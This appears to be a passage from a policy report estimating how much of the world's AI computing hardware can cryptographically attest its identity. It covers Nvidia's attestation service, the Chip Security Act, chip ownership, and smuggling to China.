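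Most likely, Hopper's current firmware signs reports only in confidential mode, and Nvidia has not considered this worth changing. The official's remark fits this explanation, since there would be little reason to examine options for hardware that could never sign reports outside that mode. But the release notes through version 1.9 don't list attestation for Hopper as an addition. An engineer with an H100 could learn more by requesting a report with the mode off, although a failure would not show whether new firmware could fix the problem.

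The exclusion directly affects export enforcement. The week Nvidia announced the software, President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a Hopper chip, to China. A neocloud with only Hopper chips could also meet Nvidia's new requirement even if none of its chips signed a report.

### How many chips it covers

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers "over 100,000" data-center GPUs and that the number is growing. Epoch AI's table gives at least 9.5 million Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to October 2025:

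100,000 / 9,500,000 ≈ 1.1%

The true share is probably lower, because the coverage figure is a year newer than the sales figure. By September 2026, Nvidia had sold about 9.6 million Blackwells (the rough estimate given earlier), 5.9 million Hopper chips, and 1.5 million A100s and A800s. The service covers about 0.6% of that 17 million total, which includes some chips no longer in use. If Elon Musk's figure is right, the Blackwells in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center alone outnumber all the chips in the service by more than five to one.

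Nvidia does not say how many of the 100,000 chips it attests and how many it only monitors. They are unlikely to be all Blackwells, since Lambda, one of the first customers, has described using the service on both Blackwell and Hopper chips. Even if all 100,000 were Blackwells, Fleet Intelligence would be attesting only about 1% of the Blackwells sold. Those chips would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the world total in September 2026. If half were Blackwells, the share of the world total would be 0.3%.

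Nearly all Blackwells can sign reports in ordinary operation, but Nvidia's service was checking at most a small fraction of them, mainly because few owners have had a reason to enroll them. The service had been generally available for only about six months, and large operators probably have their own monitoring systems. Some owners and customers also attest chips without Fleet Intelligence, but nobody publishes a count of those chips.

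### The Chip Security Act

A US bill could give more owners a reason to use the service. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to detect whether advanced chips have been diverted to prohibited destinations.

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding a group of chip export bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act is probably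 among them, since it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version in November. Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia apparently disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, who said Nvidia's representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account for Blackwell and newer chips, but the association's doubts are more plausible for older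 ones.

The Chip Security Act does not require signed reports from chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The Commerce Department would choose among them. Periodic inspections, location checks by ping and "company attestations" would all qualify. Company attestations are statements by a company and do not involve a chip's key. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a predictable schedule would give owners time to hide the evidence.

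The bill would apply to some chips that Nvidia has already sold, but only if they are later exported or transferred. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". Under US export rules, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within the same foreign country.

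Suppose a Malaysian company bought 1,000 H100s in 2024. On the most natural reading, the requirement would never apply if the company kept them in its own data center and continued using them as before. It would apply if the company sold them to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, because that would be an in-country transfer. The H100s could not sign reports in ordinary operation, but the Commerce Department could accept inspections instead. The bill also covers only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, so the department would have difficulty requiring a feature that Nvidia has not released for Hopper.

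The requirement would not cover chips that never leave the United States, or chips exported before the rule takes effect unless they later move or change hands. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the department used the full year, the rule would take effect in December 2027. At the past year's growth rate of 2.6-fold, the world's AI computing power would more than triple between September 2026 and that date.

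## The capable share under each definition

Combining each chip family's level with its sales gives the capable share:

capable share = Σ(n × c × f) for capable families / Σ(n × c × f) for all families

For each family, n is the number of chips sold, c is the computing power of one chip in H100-equivalents, and f is the fraction of the chips sold that are still in service. The numerator includes only the families that meet the chosen definition.

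The shares below are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's figures for chip sales and computing power. Epoch AI does not estimate how many chips can attest, and nobody else appears to have published an estimate. The first calculations assume that every chip sold is still in service (f = 1), and a later one drops that assumption.

### The October 2025 count

The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table runs to October 2025 for Nvidia. With Amazon's own count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place of the earlier estimate, the families compare as follows:

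| Family | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.32 | 2% | 5% |
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.65 | 27% | 30% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 6.41 | 37% | 13% |
| Google TPU | 3.10 | 18% | 29% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.14 | 7% | 12% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.02 | 6% | 4% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.71 | 4% | 6% |

The total is about 17.34 million H100-equivalents. Hopper and Blackwell are the only large families whose chips are well documented as having a certified identity key, so the share at level 2 is:

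(4.65 + 6.41) / 17.34 ≈ 64%

The A100 family makes up only about 5% of the computing power outside Hopper and Blackwell. Finding out whether every A100 has a factory key would therefore move the result by less than 2 percentage points. The same discovery about Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips could move it by 30. If all of those chips had certified keys, the share would be:

(4.65 + 6.41 + 3.10 + 1.14 + 1.02) / 17.34 ≈ 94%

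The capable share is lower when measured by number of chips instead of computing power, because Hopper and Blackwell chips average 1.3 H100-equivalents each and other makers' chips average 0.6. Hopper and Blackwell make up about 43% of the chips. The chip count matters more to an inspector who has to query chips one at a time, and computing power to a government that wants to know how much AI training the chips could support.

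Among Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell account for 97% of the computing power and 89% of the units. An estimate limited to Nvidia would make it look as if almost all installed AI computing power can prove its identity in hardware.

### Shares at each level

The next table applies every definition to the October 2025 count and to the rougher estimate for September 2026.

| Level | Chips counted | October 2025 | September 2026 |
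|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed boot | All except Huawei's and Cambricon's, which are unrated | 96% | 97% |
| 2. Device identity key | Hopper and Blackwell | 64% | 69% |
| 2, including probable cases | The same, plus the A100 family and AMD's MI350 series | 66% | 72% |
| 2, if other US makers' chips have keys | Hopper, Blackwell and all Google, Amazon and AMD chips | 94% | 96% |
| 3. Signed reports in ordinary operation | Blackwell | 37% | 58% |
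| 3, including probable cases | Blackwell and AMD's MI350 series | 38% | 60% |
| 4. Full confidential computing | Blackwells outside Grace racks | 5% | 8% |
| 4, including single-GPU use | The same, plus Hoppers used one at a time | Up to 32% | Up to 19% |
| 4, if the customer's host software counts as trusted | All Blackwells | Not yet offered | 58% |

The September 2026 column uses a world total of 42 million H100-equivalents, of which about 24.3 million are Blackwells and 4.7 million are Hoppers. Extrapolating quarterly sales gives a similar total. Makers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, the first three quarters of 2026 would add 5.7 million, 7.1 million and 9.0 million. Adding these to the 20.5 million sold by the end of 2025 gives 42.3 million.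 This gives some support to the 42 million figure, but the two calculations aren't independent because both rely on Epoch AI's data.

The split between makers is less certain, because the Blackwell figure is the total minus all other makers' shares. If Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers sold twice as much in 2026 as the estimate assumes, the capable share would fall from 69% to 65% at level 2 and from 58% to 54% at level 3.

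At level 4, the capable share depends mainly on what fraction of Blackwells are in Grace racks. The table assumes 85%. With 70% in racks, the September 2026 share would be 16%, and with 95% it would be 3%.

Counting single-GPU use raises the level 4 share because a Hopper chip working alone has no unencrypted links to other GPUs. An operator could assign each chip in an eight-GPU server to its own protected virtual machine, but then the chips couldn't work together on a large model. The "up to" figures also assume that every Hopper and standalone Blackwell is in a server with a suitable processor, and nobody has published how many are.

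All of these figures describe what chips could do if their owners cooperated. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, by comparison, attests at most 0.6% of the world's computing power.

### How errors in the counts affect the share

Errors in the A100 count would barely change the level 2 share. Adding a million A100s to the October 2025 total would lower it from 64% to 63%. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Ampere chips provided 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the end of 2024, equal to about 2.6 million A100s. Even with that figure, the share would be 62%.

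Using Nvidia's own counts of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China would raise the level 2 share by less than 2 percentage points. It would raise the level 3 share from 37% to 42%, because the extra chips are all Blackwells.

Larger changes in the share would require several errors that push it in the same direction. Lowering the Hopper and Blackwell totals by 15% and raising Google's, Amazon's and AMD's by 25% gives a level 2 share of 55%. The opposite adjustments give 72%. Adjustments this large are close to the ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for many individual chips, and errors in different companies' totals would probably partly cancel out, so the true share is likely to be well inside the range of 55% to 72%.

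The chip makers that Epoch AI omits are a separate source of error. It thinks they hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they held a full 10% and none of their chips had certified keys, the level 2 share would fall to:

0.64 × 0.9 ≈ 57%

Chips that owners have received but not yet switched on affect level 3 more than level 2. The earlier figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 assumes that installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, the figure falls to about 12 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The idle chips would be the newest ones, so Blackwell's share of operating computing power would be lower than its share of sales:

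| Chips counted at the end of 2025 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 65% | 42% |
| Operating chips, with a one-quarter delay | 65% | 36% |
| Operating chips, with a two-quarter delay | 65% | 28% |

Level 2 stays the same because Hopper and Blackwell made up nearly the same share of sales throughout this period.

The share also depends on the unit of measurement. H100-equivalents compare chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, but Blackwells can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hoppers can't. The B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Counting B300s at their 4-bit speed, with everything else unchanged, would raise Blackwell's October 2025 share from 37% to about 50%. IFP still prefers the 8-bit comparison because, at the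 end of 2025, it knew of no leading AI company that was benefiting from the 4-bit speed when training large models.

### Chip lifetimes and retirement

The table below applies average lifespans of five and three years to the whole October 2025 count. These lifespans come from Epoch AI's older model and were used earlier for the A100. The table uses the approximate average age of the chips sold in each year.

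| Year of sale | All chips (millions of H100-equivalents) | Hopper and Blackwell (millions) | Still working, five-year average | Still working, three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 87% | 42% |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 97% | 70% |
| 2024 | 5.17 | 3.32 | 99% | 87% |
| 2025 | 10.60 | 6.69 | Nearly 100% | 96% |

With a three-year average chip lifespan, about 10% of the total computing power is lost. The level 2 share remains 64%, because the lost chips include Hoppers as well as A100s and older TPUs. The level 3 share rises from 37% to 39%, since almost all Blackwells are too new to have failed. With a five-year average lifespan, neither share changes noticeably. Retiring every A100 and keeping everything else would raise the level 2 share only to 65%.

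These lifespans describe hardware failure. Owners can also retire working chips, but they had little reason to in 2026. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% that year as supply tightened. In its estimate of how many chips the cloud company CoreWeave owns, Epoch AI assumes no retirements in 2026 because customers still wanted older generations.

Chips stop being used for the most demanding work sooner. IFP found that developers had used recent chip generations to train leading models for about four years on average. On that basis, it expected Hopper chips to remain useful for such training throughout 2026. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three years, so IFP expects this period to shorten. A chip that is no longer used to train leading models can still run finished ones for years, and a regulator interested in all AI computing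 would still have to count it.

### How the share has changed since 2022

Applying the same calculation to earlier dates shows that levels 2 and 3 have followed very different paths.

| Date | Total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Level 2: Hopper and Blackwell | Level 3: Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.28 | 14% | 0% |
| End of 2023 | 1.57 | 66% | 0% |
| End of 2024 | 6.75 | 65% | 8% |
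| End of 2025 | 20.5 | 65% | 42% |
| September 2026 | 42 | 69% | 58% |

The shares for 2022 and 2023 are somewhat too high because of the gaps in the early years of Epoch AI's table.

The Level 2 share rose quickly when the H100 replaced the A100, then stayed at about two-thirds. At the end of 2023, A100s and A800s provided about 60% of the computing power outside the capable group. A year later they provided less than 15% of that computing power, and the rest came from other companies' chips. Sales of those chips grew about as fast as Nvidia's, so the share will not rise much further as older chips wear out.

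The Level 3 share rose from zero to more than half in about two years, less time than Petrie and Aarne estimate older chips take to stop being useful. The share could rise this quickly because it can grow without any old chips leaving service. Makers sold more computing power in the first nine months of 2026 than in all previous years combined.

In Epoch AI's older estimate, Hopper provided 3% of the computing power in Nvidia's installed base in the first quarter of 2023, 49% a year later and 77% by the end of 2024. Ampere still provided 21% at that point, and Volta 2%. The newer sales table gives Ampere only 7% of Nvidia's total on the same date, mainly because the older method counts more A100s. The newer table also includes the first Blackwells, which the older estimate leaves out.

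In the older data, a generation and its predecessors together tend to fall below half of Nvidia's total about four years after the generation appears. Hopper's own share fell below half in the third quarter of 2025, roughly three years after its first sales, and was about 16% by September 2026.

IFP estimated in December 2025 that Hopper would make up slightly over a third of the two newest generations' combined computing power at the end of the year. The figures used here give a similar share of 35% (4.7 / 13.3).

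### A projection to the end of 2027

A projection needs assumptions about total sales, each company's share of them and the mix of Nvidia's chips. The base case makes three:

- Quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.
- Nvidia keeps the 65.5% share of new computing power that it had in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.
- Rubin chips provide 70% of the computing power Nvidia sells from October 2026 onward, and Blackwells provide the rest.

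The Rubin assumption is slightly cautious compared with Blackwell's sales. Blackwell chips provided 79% of the computing power Nvidia sold in their first four quarters on sale.

Under these assumptions, makers would sell about 94 million H100-equivalents between October 2026 and the end of 2027, bringing the total to 136 million. The level 3 share would be:

(24.3 + 0.655 × 94) / 136 ≈ 63%

The alternatives below change one assumption at a time. Level 4 here has the strict meaning, which excludes Grace racks.

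| Scenario for the end of 2027 | Total (millions) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 136 | 67% | 63% | 36% |
| Quarterly sales stop growing after 2026 | 98 | 67% | 62% | 31% |
| Nvidia's share of new sales falls to 50% | 136 | 56% | 52% | 28% |
| Rubin provides only 40% of Nvidia's sales | 136 | 67% | 63% | 24% |
| All TPUs sold from October 2026 have certified keys | 136 | 82% | 63% | 36% |

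Slower growth barely changes the results for levels 2 and 3, although the scenario removes more than a quarter of the total. This is useful because growth is hard to predict. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected spending on AI infrastructure to keep rising about 70% a year and chips to become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these would increase the computing power sold by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 a year. But it noted that annual spending was approaching $1 trillion and might not keep growing so quickly after 2026.

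Even if every Hopper were retired by the end of 2027, the base-case share at level 2 would fall only from 67% to 65%.

Competition has a larger effect. The Level 2 share would fall by 11 percentage points if Nvidia lost sales to companies whose chips have no documented key. It would rise by 15 points if Google's new chips have one, but it is still uncertain whether they do.

The largest change is at level 4, where the share was 8% in September 2026. Almost all of the increase comes from Rubin, so it depends on how quickly Nvidia can deliver those chips and whether they work as Nvidia describes.

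### Shares by owner

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They owned about 60% of Nvidia's chips.

The shares below combine Epoch AI's estimates of each company's Nvidia purchases with Epoch AI's counts of other chips. We assume that each large US cloud company bought Hoppers and Blackwells in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China. The shares exclude the chips that Microsoft and Meta design themselves.

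| Owner, end of 2025 | Total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Level 2: Hopper and Blackwell | Level 3: Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% | 15% |
| Microsoft | 3.1 | 90% | 60% |
| Amazon | 2.3 | 50% | 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 75% | 50% |
| CoreWeave | 0.8 | Nearly 100% | 60% |
| Chinese companies, recorded sales | 1.2 | 30% | 0% |

Google owns the most computing power and has the lowest level 2 share in the table, because about three-quarters of its total is in TPUs. If the v6e and v7 TPUs have their own certified keys, Google's share would rise from 25% to about 83%. Whether they do affects the world total more than any other unknown, because Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

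Meta's share is lower than Microsoft's because Meta buys more from AMD. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of all AMD's MI300X chips in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI treats these as high estimates, so both companies' level 2 shares may be slightly higher than the table shows.

CoreWeave's figures come from its own disclosures. Epoch AI estimates that the company was running about 497,000 GPUs with the computing power of 781,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them were Hoppers or Blackwells, the number of Blackwells, b, follows from the total:

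2.53b + (497,000 − b) = 781,000

This gives about 186,000 Blackwells, which provide 60% of CoreWeave's computing power.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner rather than by user, so the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent appear under cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. This suits an estimate of attestation because the owner usually controls the firmware and the confidential-computing setting.

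The five largest owners, together with CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI and Chinese companies, account for about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Most of the rest may belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies and to government-backed projects in countries such as France, Singapore and Canada. These chips are nearly all Hoppers or Blackwells, so their level 2 share is close to 100%. But an inspector would have to deal with many more owners to reach them.

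### Countries and smuggled chips

Ownership does not show where a chip is, since US companies also build data centers abroad. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate location separately. In October 2026, it estimated that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including Chinese-made chips.

There is no public breakdown of chip families by country, but the totals limit how much the mix can differ between countries. If every TPU, Trainium and AMD chip were in the United States, Hopper and Blackwell would make up about 61% of the computing power there in September 2026, compared with 69% worldwide. Almost everything outside the United States and China would be Nvidia's. Some TPUs and AMD chips are certainly abroad, so the real difference is smaller. The level 2 share is still probably higher in third countries, where US officials worry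 about diversion, than in the United States.

Chinese companies' recorded chips totaled about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter. Huawei's chips made up most of this. Nvidia's H800 and H20 provided about 0.34 million, so the level 2 share was 29%. The level 3 share was zero because Nvidia could not legally sell Blackwells to China.

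These figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI says its estimate is somewhat higher than those by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, although each median falls within the others' intervals. The evidence comes mainly from indictments and news reports. In one 2026 case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million, and possibly $2.5 billion, to China.

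Smuggling does not change the world share. Epoch AI counts a chip when Nvidia sells it, so a smuggled chip is already in the total. It does change China's share. If all the smuggled chips were Hoppers or Blackwells, the level 2 share in China would be:

- **Low estimate:** (0.34 + 0.3) / (1.16 + 0.3) ≈ 44%
- **High estimate:** (0.34 + 1.6) / (1.16 + 1.6) ≈ 70%

Any smuggled A100s would lower both figures. Including smuggled chips also helps reconcile two estimates of China's share of the world total. Recorded chips in China were about 6% of the world total at the end of 2025, while customs data put about 10% of computing power there. Adding smuggled chips raises the first estimate to between 7% and 13%. The estimates cover different dates, so the agreement is only approximate.

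In the ownership data, smuggled chips are mostly counted under the smaller owners. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia correctly identified its sales to the largest customers and that most smuggled chips passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. The smaller owners were recorded as holding roughly 3.4 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, but between 9% and 47% of that total could have been in China.

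A high level 2 share in China would not help an inspector find these chips, because whoever holds them has good reason to ignore requests. The keys would be more useful at the data centers the chips left. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. With a list of the ordered chips' keys, an inspector could query the chips that remained and work out which ones were missing. Any Blackwells could answer while running, but the owner would have to stop the Hoppers and restart them in confidential mode.
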